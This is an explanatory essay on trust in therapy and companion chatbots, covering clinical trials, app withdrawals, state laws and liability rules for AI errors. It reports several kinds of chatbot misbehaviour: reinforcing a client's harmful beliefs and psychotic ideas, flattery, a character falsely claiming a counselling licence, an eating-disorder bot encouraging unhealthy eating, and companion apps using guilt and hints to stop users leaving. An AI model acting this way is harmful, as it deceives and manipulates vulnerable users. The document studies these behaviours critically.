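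| Must keep disclosures confidential, with exceptions such as signs of abuse | The provider's privacy terms and general privacy law apply, with extra rules in Utah | The provider's privacy terms and general privacy law apply |
| Must act on a risk of suicide | Depends on the product and on state law | Depends on the provider's safeguards and on state law |
| Must not abandon a patient | The provider can usually close or change the service | The same |

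None of these duties binds the software itself. Providers take on some voluntarily, and courts or legislatures may impose others, as the Hangzhou court did when it set a stricter standard for counselling services. IFLScience's *AI chatbots found to violate ethical standards* quotes Iftikhar as saying that human therapists face boards and malpractice claims, while chatbots have no established regulatory framework. Her claim about chatbots was slightly too strong even in October 2025, when she presented the study, because three US states had already passed laws on AI therapy.

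A chatbot can also claim a licence it doesn't have. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a "Therapist" character on the platform Character.AI that claims to be a licensed counsellor and has had more than 40 million conversations. A small notice tells users to treat everything the character says as fiction. Pennsylvania has sued over the platform's psychiatrist characters, alleging unlicensed medical practice (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*).

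### The bond with Therabot

Patients can form a strong bond with a chatbot that has none of a therapist's duties. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four. On average, they sent 260 messages and spent just over six hours on it.

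Participants rated their *therapeutic alliance* with Therabot (the trust and cooperation between patient and therapist) at 3.59 on average, on a questionnaire whose short form normally runs from 1 to 5. Heinz and colleagues consider this comparable to outpatients' ratings of human therapists, but the comparison relies on other studies because nobody in the trial was assigned a human therapist. Ratings varied widely (standard deviation 1.27), so some users felt little connection.

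Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot. But some of that improvement might have happened without it. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial, scores on a 27-point depression scale fell over eight weeks by 7.9 points with Therabot and by 4.2 points on the waiting list. The chatbot's apparent benefit was therefore 3.7 points, a little under half of the Therabot group's improvement. Participants knew which group they were in, so some of this benefit may have come from expecting to feel better.

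The trial tested Therabot under human supervision. Staff checked its replies after it sent them, and contacted participants 13 times to correct inappropriate ones, such as medical advice. They intervened another 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts. The 106 participants sent about 260 messages each, so staff made roughly one correction for every 2,100 messages. Errors were rare, but a research team was responsible for dealing with them. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI system was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health care.

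Participants could reasonably trust Therabot because staff were watching over them. The same trust could be misplaced in an unsupervised chatbot, even if its replies were just as good. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance*, 2026) also report an early alliance with the chatbot Clare among 527 people who had sought it out themselves, so the bond does not depend on taking part in a clinical trial.

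### Newer trials

In a larger trial, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with a chatbot, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a scale from 0 to 21, anxiety fell by about two points more in the chatbot group than in either of the others. The team's second article, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (2026), gives average scores for 977 students in what appears to be largely the same trial, with higher scores meaning worse symptoms.

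| Group | Anxiety, before → after | Depression, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 7.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 6.7 |
| Group therapy | 7.5 → 8.7 | 8.2 → 7.9 |
| Waiting list | 7.5 → 8.7 | 7.9 → 8.9 |

Chatbot users' anxiety scores improved by less than one point. Most of the chatbot's two-point advantage came from the other groups getting worse, and group therapy did no better against anxiety than no treatment. The trial is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can match good human therapy. Participants' symptoms were also mild on average, and the researchers excluded people with severe disorders, who have the most to lose from bad care. Licensed clinicians reviewed conversations that the software flagged as risky, so the chatbot had human support.

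A general chatbot may work about as well as one designed for therapy. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Compared with no treatment, depression scores fell by almost half a standard deviation in both chatbot groups. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure, though the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Users may therefore get similar help from a chatbot whose provider never offered therapy.

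Across many trials, the benefits look smaller. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which chatbots reduced depression by about 0.2 standard deviations. A stricter statistical method could not rule out zero effect, and the reduction in anxiety was not significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* similarly found an improvement in depression, of 0.4 standard deviations, but none in anxiety. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, the depression scores of 76 patients waiting for therapy in London improved by about 2.6 points whether or not they had a chatbot, though 30 patients dropped out.

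Trust in a therapist is partly a prediction of how good the treatment will be, but it may also make the treatment work. Shoshani and colleagues found that students who felt a stronger alliance with the chatbot used it more and improved more. A patient who trusts a chatbot enough to do its exercises may benefit because of that trust. Improvement could also cause the stronger alliance, since people who feel better may credit the chatbot. If trust does help, warning every user that the chatbot has nothing to lose could make the treatment less effective.

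### What therapists saw in chatbot sessions

Iftikhar and colleagues examined how language models behave when told to act as counsellors. For 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors wrote instructions for the models based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps patients question unhelpful thoughts. They tried the models on themselves in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from real, published conversations.

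The practitioners identified 15 kinds of ethical violation. One simulated client believed her father wished she had never been born, and the model reinforced this belief, which a CBT therapist would normally have questioned. Such agreement works against the treatment, though it might do little harm in a chat about films.

Another client wrote at 3:30 in the morning about feeling lonely and depressed. The model replied that it could not provide the help the client needed and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted. One of the psychologists called this abandonment and wanted the reply to give a crisis line's number and explain the chatbot's limits with compassion.

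When a user may be in danger, a chatbot risks going beyond its competence if it continues the conversation and abandoning the user if it stops. Human therapists can avoid both by handing the patient over to someone better qualified. A chatbot can do this only if its provider has arranged for somebody to take over.

The study shows that these failures happen, but not how often. The psychologists also didn't judge any human therapists' sessions for comparison. One of the 15 violations, "deceptive empathy", covers phrases such as "I understand", so almost any warm chatbot would commit it. The models were old, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

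Tests of later models still find serious failures. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports a study from March 2026 in which researchers gave several versions of ChatGPT prompts typical of someone with psychosis. The researchers judged that every version gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies too often for clinical use. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may do better.

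Other researchers have turned professional codes into tests. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores simulated counselling replies from 1 to 5 on each of the APA's five general principles. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) uses Chinese codes and guidelines to test, among other things, whether a model directs people to the right kind of service. A high-scoring model behaves more like a conscientious counsellor, but its score does not make anyone responsible for a patient when the model fails.

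### Young people who tell nobody

In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of these, 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice, which would be about 8.2 million people nationwide. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. A similar survey a year earlier found that 13.1% had used chatbots for this purpose, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

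Of those who had used chatbots this way, 43% did so at least monthly and 63% had told nobody. These percentages come from only about 190 users, so they could easily be off by several points. A conversation with a therapist is also private, but the therapist keeps records and answers to a licensing board. If a teenager keeps a chatbot's advice secret, no parent or doctor can notice if it is bad.

Users seldom complained, and 92% called the advice somewhat or very helpful. RAND cautions that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice. A 14-year-old may also find it hard to recognise poor care. The peer counsellors in Iftikhar and colleagues' study could correct a model's mistakes because they had training that most users would lack.

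### The case for a listener with nothing to lose

Some people may speak more freely because a chatbot has no stake in what they say. It won't think less of them, tell their friends or be upset by their problems. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who believed they were talking to a computer were less afraid of being judged, and more willing to disclose things and express sadness, than people who believed a human was operating it. Nicholas Jacobson, the Therabot trial's senior author, had a similar impression of its users. Shoshani and colleagues found that very lonely students used the chatbot in their trial about twice as much as students who were not lonely, but the trial did not measure whether the lonely students disclosed more.

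A therapist's duties could also discourage disclosure, since someone with suicidal thoughts may hide them from a therapist who would have to act on them. They might tell a chatbot sooner, but this helps only if the chatbot responds well or leads them to a person who can help. Talking to a chatbot is also less private than it seems, because the provider may store the conversation and let its staff read it. *The opportunities and risks of large language models in mental health* (2024) argues that users should receive clear information about confidentiality and AI's role in their care.

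For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no care. Dartmouth reports that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that minimally adequate treatment reaches only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries and 8% in poorer ones. Average waits for mental health services exceed three months.

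How much this argument supports chatbots depends on how many users would otherwise have seen a therapist. Suppose a therapist lowers a patient's depression score by five points and a chatbot lowers it by two. If 30 of 100 chatbot users would otherwise have had therapy, those 30 each miss out on three points of improvement and the other 70 each gain two, for a net gain of 50 points. If 50 would have had therapy, the result is a net loss of 50 points. In this example, the chatbot does more good than harm as long as it replaces therapy for fewer than 40% of its users.

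The true share is unknown. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor had almost twice the odds of using a chatbot for advice, so many users already have some contact with care. They may use a chatbot between appointments rather than in place of them. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that Shoshani and colleagues think chatbots are best suited to supporting other care or helping people early. But a calculation based on averages leaves out rare disasters, and a suicide would outweigh small improvements for a great many people.

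### When the provider withdraws

In June 2025, Woebot Health shut down Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots. According to JMIR Publications, researchers had earlier used a short version of the alliance questionnaire to study the bond that users formed with it. Andrew Ng, who chaired the company's board, took that study as a sign that software could help bring the empathy of human relationships to millions of people.

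The shutdown ended the service for all its users at once. The APA's code does not bind software companies, so Woebot Health did not have to consider who would look after each user next. Users had to find other help themselves, and those with the strongest bond to the chatbot probably had the most to lose.

Withdrawing a chatbot sometimes protects people. Iftikhar and colleagues report that the US National Eating Disorders Association replaced its entire helpline staff with a chatbot, then suspended the chatbot five days later after it encouraged unhealthy eating. Suspending it was clearly right, but the association should not have removed the staff who could have taken over.

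### Laws that keep a licensed person responsible

Illinois tried to restore a professional's responsibility in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Under the act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may give only administrative or supplementary support (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Professionals may not let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, make independent therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan AI produces (DLA Piper, 2025). A state department can impose civil penalties for violations.

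Other states have followed or chosen milder rules. Nevada forbids providers from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care, with penalties of $15,000 (Association of Health Care Journalists, *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care*, 2025). Utah allows therapy chatbots that disclose they are AI and keep users' data private, while New York requires chatbots to detect users at risk of self-harm (Lopopolo, *U.S. states are all over the map*, 2026). By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots (Ruder, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, 2026). These bans mostly rest on the states' power to license professionals (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026).

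Such laws are easier to enforce against advertising than against harmful conversations. Anyone can report an app that calls itself a therapist, but a harmful conversation is private, and most young users tell nobody. If regulators discovered one in every 100 harmful conversations and fined the provider $15,000 for it, each harmful conversation would cost the provider only $150 on average.

The rules also leave gaps. The Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Travis Gilly's argument that the Illinois rule on patients' consent to AI covers psychiatric nurses but not psychiatrists, because it leaves out physicians. General chatbots are a larger gap. *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that in August 2026 California's legislature was considering SB 903, a bill to ban advertising chatbots as therapy. A provider could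 comply with such a rule by dropping the word "therapy", while its users kept asking for the same help. If the result in Kuta and colleagues' trial holds, these users would get similar help, with no professional responsible for it.

The Illinois law also seems to rule out supervised chatbots in ordinary care, because it forbids professionals to let AI communicate therapeutically with clients, even if somebody checks the replies. This prevents harm from careless supervision, but it also denies patients on waiting lists the arrangement that worked in the Therabot trial. Legislators could instead allow such chatbots if a named, licensed clinician reviews the risky conversations and can lose their licence for neglecting that review. The number of conversations would have to be manageable, or the clinician could become as careless as many developers are when they approve AI agents' actions.

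## AI companions: attachment on one side and control on the other

Friends have something at stake even though they have no professional licence to lose. Either can hurt the other, perhaps by breaking a confidence, and either can leave. Staying also takes time they could spend with other people, so a person who keeps turning up gives the other some evidence of caring.

Suppose someone who is ill for months thinks a friend is equally likely to care about them or merely to enjoy their company. Suppose also that a friend who cares has an 80% chance of continuing to visit, and one who only enjoys their company has a 20% chance. If the visits continue, the probability that the friend cares rises from 50% to 80%. A companion chatbot, which developers design for friendship or romance, would answer every message during the illness whether or not it cared, so its constant availability is no evidence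 either way.

In *Emotional Reliance on AI*, Cheong, Chen and colleagues point out that even a generous friend eventually objects to endless complaints, while a chatbot never tires or takes offence. They argue that trust between people requires vulnerability, and they worry that people who get used to confiding without risk will become less willing to risk confiding in each other. The idea came from a workshop with thirteen researchers, who did not test it. The opposite is also conceivable, since rehearsing a difficult confession with a chatbot may make it easier to confess to a friend.

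| | Friend | Companion chatbot | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the user's behaviour cost them? | Hurt feelings, a broken confidence | Nothing | A subscription |
| Can they leave? | Yes | Only if the provider builds that in | Yes, and it can leave every user at once |
| What do they give up by staying? | Time and other company | Nothing | The cost of running the service |

The user can close the app for good without hurting anybody, but only the provider can change the companion's personality or keep it running.

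### Replika in 2023

The companion app Replika shows how suddenly a provider can use that control. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened after Italy's data protection authority ordered the app on 3 February 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, and chatbots that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, Luka let people who had joined before February switch back.

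Some users are so attached to an AI companion that they expect to mourn its loss. In a survey of 101 Replika users from Reddit forums, people felt closer to their Replika on average than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined permanently losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. The scores were 47 for a favourite brand, 64 for Replika and 75 for a pet. They expected to be equally disappointed by losing Replika or a favourite app, but to mourn Replika more. These were devoted users who volunteered on fan forums, and Replika's chief executive helped to recruit the second group, so the figures don't describe companion users in general.

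The researchers also analysed 12,793 posts on Replika forums from January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 per day, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The total number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). Upset people post more than contented ones, so these counts can't show how many users suffered. Still, the reaction worried moderators enough that they posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

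To test whether such changes cause distress, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined their companion turning cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. Having the option to switch back lowered the rating from 51 to 39.

Users could mourn a companion even when an update improved it. In a further experiment, 302 users imagined different updates. Mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language. It averaged 40 when the companion could talk to thousands more people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. A friend's attention is valuable partly because the friend could have given it to someone else. The last update made it obvious that a companion app's attention was never scarce in that way.

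### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

A general chatbot can become a companion even if its provider doesn't sell it as one. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest that followed. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Lai argues that users who thought of their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model could not imagine moving it to another service, so they could only protest. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days.

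On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second and final time on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% could mean about 100,000 people. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March, so anyone who had moved to it had to move again.

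For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts about keeping GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or the continuity of a relationship, and 28% said that no other model was an adequate replacement. Wu also describes a less visible change from September 2025, when ChatGPT became able to switch models partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. A person could lose their usual companion when they most wanted to talk to it.

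Neither set of posts represents ChatGPT's users as a whole. Lai's came from only 381 accounts, and people who grieve in public may exaggerate. Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts, so the percentages are approximate.

OpenAI's decision can be defended. GPT-4o's flattery had forced the company to withdraw an update, and OpenAI presented reduced unhealthy emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements. If flattery explained part of the attachment, some users may be better off with a model that flatters less. But OpenAI made that judgment for them, and users who disagreed still lost the model.

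### Simulated stakes

A chatbot can generate text about being hurt or lonely if the user leaves, which gives it a *simulated stake*. A friend who says such a thing gives some evidence of real feeling, because a friend caught pretending may lose the friendship. A chatbot has nothing to lose by generating these words, as was also true of the offer of compensation that Liang received in China.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp studied how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They collected 200 farewells per app, each after four message exchanges. They call these "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversation. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI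 and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

The 37% figure is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%. About 21% of the manipulative replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot emotionally. Such replies followed roughly 8% of all farewells on the five apps. Other manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something worth staying for, or described physically holding the user back.

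The researchers also looked at real conversations with Flourish, Cleverbot (an older chatbot) and a chatbot from an earlier experiment. Between 12% and 23% of these conversations contained a goodbye. If people say goodbye equally often on the other five apps, about 4% to 9% of conversations there would include a manipulative reply. The share would be higher for long conversations, because people are more likely to say goodbye in them.

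The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received a randomly chosen reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 adults read a single farewell exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
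|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

When the chatbot replied, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", people stayed 26 seconds longer than when it said an ordinary goodbye. This claim to need the user was the least effective of the manipulative replies, and guilt did not explain its effect. Of the participants who answered it, 54% were polite and 21% objected. One told the chatbot that it would stop existing. Many people apparently showed the chatbot ordinary courtesy without believing that it would suffer.

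Participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year might feel guiltier. Cheong and colleagues cite research in which some Replika users felt obliged to look after their chatbot's feelings. Comparing manipulative messages with an ordinary goodbye exaggerates the effect of manipulation, because any question or hint invites a reply. A fairer comparison would include a harmless question, such as whether the user wants a reminder tomorrow.

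The results suggest that providers that want to keep their users are more likely to remove the pleas than the hints. The pleas made people want to quit, while the hints kept people longest without increasing their intention to quit. The audit can't show whether developers wrote these replies into their apps or the models learned them in training.

### Humanlike design and trust with money at risk

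Simulated feelings are part of a wider effort to make chatbots seem human. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such design makes people trust a chatbot more. The researchers assigned 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to one of four versions of the same chatbot. They varied its presentation, such as whether it had a human name and an informal style, independently of how warm and sociable it was.

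After a conversation about everyday topics, participants played a trust game. Each had 100 points, which they could convert to cash, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. Someone who sent 40 points would keep 60, and the chatbot would receive 120. The participant would finish with 120 points if the chatbot returned half, or 60 if it returned nothing. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was motivated to maximise its own points, so it had a simulated stake that conflicted with theirs.

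Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for humanlikeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages. But they entrusted almost exactly the same amount of money to it as to the least humanlike version. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations in the amount entrusted.

The differences between countries appeared in the trust people reported, not in the money they sent. In Brazil, humanlike design increased reported trust and made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human presentation but little warmth lowered both. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory.

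People can therefore find a chatbot more human and enjoy talking to it without expecting it to treat them generously. The experiment is weaker evidence about companions, because a conversation about food gives people little reason to become attached. Someone might also send a chatbot points without confiding a secret to it, or the reverse.

### Companions and loneliness

Many young people use AI for company. Gallup and Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, while about 93% had at least one strong friendship in person. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% of the Poles.

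Young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness led to the use or resulted from it. Users could be lonelier even if companions reduced loneliness. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of those 300 use a companion, compared with a quarter of the other 700. That makes 325 users, of whom 150, or 46%, are lonely at first. If the companion ends loneliness for 30 of them and makes nobody lonely, 37% of users are still lonely, compared with 22% of the 675 people who don't use one.

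*Do AI companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an article on the site of a company with its own app, summarises experiments in which a session with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. Over 12 months, however, a study of more than 2,000 adults found that greater use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and that lonelier people turned to chatbots more. Following people over time helps to establish which came first, but it can't rule out that something else caused both. For example, somebody whose marriage is slowly failing may use a chatbot more in spring and feel lonelier by autumn, even if the chatbot made no difference.

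In a 2025 trial, OpenAI and MIT randomly assigned participants a type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use it. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier, but this is only a correlation because the amount of use wasn't randomised. To measure the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random and follow people for months.

The short-term relief and the long-term link with loneliness could both be real. A companion might ease a bad evening while taking time that the user would have spent making friends. Or it might have no lasting effect on loneliness but attract people who are becoming lonelier.

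### Three ways of trusting a companion too much

Users can overestimate the accuracy of a chatbot that gives advice. It is less clear what users of a companion chatbot could be wrong about, but one possibility is that they falsely believe it cares. In an earlier survey by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries rated a chatbot after a short conversation, and 75% described it as at least somewhat conscious. But when the researchers asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People may rate a chatbot as conscious without holding a firm belief about it.

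People can become attached to an AI companion without believing anything false about it. Lai quotes a user who evidently knew that GPT-4o was software but called it "not just LLM, code to me". That user may have judged the companion accurately and still been devastated to lose it, as people can grieve for a character in a novel. Fortune quotes another user who wrote "He understood", which sounds more like a belief about the model's mind. This user may have expected an understanding that the model did not have.

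Unwise disclosure is easier to identify because it depends on a mistake about the provider. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports on a survey of young people in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of those with an AI companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. Their trust is misplaced if they forget that the provider may keep what they write. Someone who knows this and confides anyway has accepted a risk, and their trust may still be well calibrated.

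Users can also be wrong about how long a companion will last. GPT-4o remained in ChatGPT for 641 days after its release, so anyone who expected to keep it for five years was badly mistaken. De Freitas and colleagues report that Replika charged $69.96 for a year and $299.99 for a lifetime subscription. Lifetime subscribers saved money only after more than four years, and they could not stop Luka from changing the companion in the meantime. Forum posts mentioning refunds rose from three before the 2023 update to 321 after it. Researchers could measure this kind of misplaced trust by asking users how likely their companion is to change within a year, then comparing the answers with how often providers make changes.

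## Ways of making someone answerable for AI errors

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that under US law an AI system cannot own property or owe anything, and that courts can't order software to pay damages. The user therefore bears the loss from an error unless another person or a company is made to bear it. The main ways of arranging this differ in whether they deter carelessness, signal confidence or compensate the user. Limits on what a system may do instead prevent harm directly.

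| Remedy | Does it deter carelessness? | Does it signal confidence? | Does it compensate the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider liability | Yes, if users can detect and prove errors | Hardly, because the law binds good and bad providers alike | Yes, for the losses the law covers |
| Voluntary refund or warranty | Yes, if the provider really pays | Yes, because the promise costs a bad provider more | Up to the promised share |
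| Insurance | Only if the insured company keeps part of the loss or pays more for a riskier system | Perhaps, if the insurer tests the system first | Yes, up to the policy's limit |
| A professional who signs off | It deters the professional but not the provider | Yes, if the review is thorough | Often, through the professional's insurance |
| Limits on what the system may do | No, but they prevent some errors and make others reversible | No | No |

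### A refund that makes the system safer

Suppose an AI system makes an error in 1% of tasks and each error costs the user $1,000, an average of $10 per task. The user can spend $5 worth of time checking each result and catch 80% of the errors. The provider can instead cut the error rate to 0.2% by spending $3 per task.

With no refund, the provider bears none of the loss and has no reason to spend the $3. The user checks, because checking lowers the expected cost per task from $10 to $7 ($5 for the check and $2 for the errors it misses).

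Now suppose the provider refunds 60% of every loss. If the user doesn't check, refunds cost the provider $6 per task at the old error rate and $1.20 at the new one, so spending $3 to lower the rate saves $4.80. The user bears the remaining $400 of each error, which at the new rate averages $0.80 per task, far too little to justify a $5 check.

| Cost per task | No refund | 60% refund |
|---|---|---|
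| User's checking | $5.00 | $0 |
| Provider's improvement | $0 | $3.00 |
| Errors, borne by the user | $2.00 | $0.80 |
| Errors, borne by the provider | $0 | $1.20 |
| Total | $7.00 | $5.00 |

The user checks less, which is justified because the system has become more accurate. The provider is $4.20 worse off per task and the user $6.20 better off, so both would gain if the provider also raised its price by $5. The promise would also be a credible signal, because a rival that couldn't improve its system would pay $6 per task in refunds and lose money making the same promise for the same $5.

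Providers may still not offer such refunds, because users who trust a system too much see little value in them. A user who thinks the system makes one error in 10,000 tasks values the refund at $0.06 per task, so they won't pay $5 for it. Misplaced trust can therefore remove a provider's commercial reason to take on a stake.

### When a refund makes users careless

The same refund does harm if the provider has no affordable way to improve the system. The user expects to lose $4 per task without checking and $5.80 with checking, so they stop checking. Errors stay at 1% and nobody catches them, so the total cost rises from $7 to $10. The user is $3 better off, but the provider pays $6 more.

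In this example, users stop checking once the refund exceeds 37.5%. If the improvement cost the provider $4.50 instead of $3, the provider would make it only if the refund exceeded 56.25%. With a 50% refund, users would then stop checking but the provider wouldn't improve the system, and the total cost would be $10. The total would be $7 with no refund and $6.50 with a 60% refund, so a moderate refund can be worse than no refund or a larger one.

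A refund can also create misplaced trust. If the provider promises to refund 60% of losses but pays only half of all claims, it bears 30% of the losses, which is too little to make it improve the system. Users who believe the promise still stop checking, and the total is again $10.

The provider could refund only users who had checked. This restores the $7 outcome if nobody but the user can reduce errors. But if the provider could have improved the system for $3, the condition gives it little reason to do so, because the user's checks would already catch most errors and the improvement would save only $0.96 in refunds. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the original example that is the provider, but it may be the user if they can spot errors at a glance.

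### Provider liability and contract terms

Legal liability works like a compulsory refund. If a court would award full compensation but only one harmed user in ten makes a successful claim, the provider bears 10% of the losses, which would not change anyone's behaviour in the example.

The 2024 Air Canada ruling on chatbot errors is narrower than its fame suggests. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, found the airline liable for negligence because it had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate. A company that had taken such care might have won. Air Canada also argued that its contract terms protected it, but it never supplied the relevant terms, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether they would have.

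Since January 2026, a Californian law, AB 316, has ruled out the airline's other argument, that the chatbot was responsible for itself, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). The law applies to companies that develop, adapt or use an AI system. A user still needs grounds for a claim, such as negligence or a defective product. A US court has also allowed discrimination claims to proceed against Workday, a maker of recruitment software, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Workday could then be liable along with the employers.

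Contract terms mostly push losses onto customers. JPMorgan leaves clients with the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), as the retail brokers do with their trading agents. A cap on liability can also undo the effect of a refund. If a provider caps its liability at a year's fees, a user who pays $20 a month can recover at most $240 from a $1,000 error, or 24%. In the example, the provider would improve the system only if it bore at least 37.5% of the loss. But terms between two businesses don't bind consumers or regulators, so they can't remove a consumer's rights.

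### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, limits this use of contract terms. The final text (Council of the EU, 2024) treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, even if they offer the system free of charge as part of their business. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the provider was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Providers cannot exclude this liability in their terms, and a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. The Hangzhou court, by contrast, counted a provider's warnings in the provider's favour.

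The directive covers only some kinds of loss.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Medically recognised psychological injury from a defective chatbot | Yes |
| Family photos that a defective AI agent deletes | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
| A shop's customer records that an agent deletes | No, because the shop uses the data professionally |
| Savings that a trading agent loses | No, because the loss is purely financial |
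| Overpayment for a flight after a chatbot's wrong answer | No, for the same reason |
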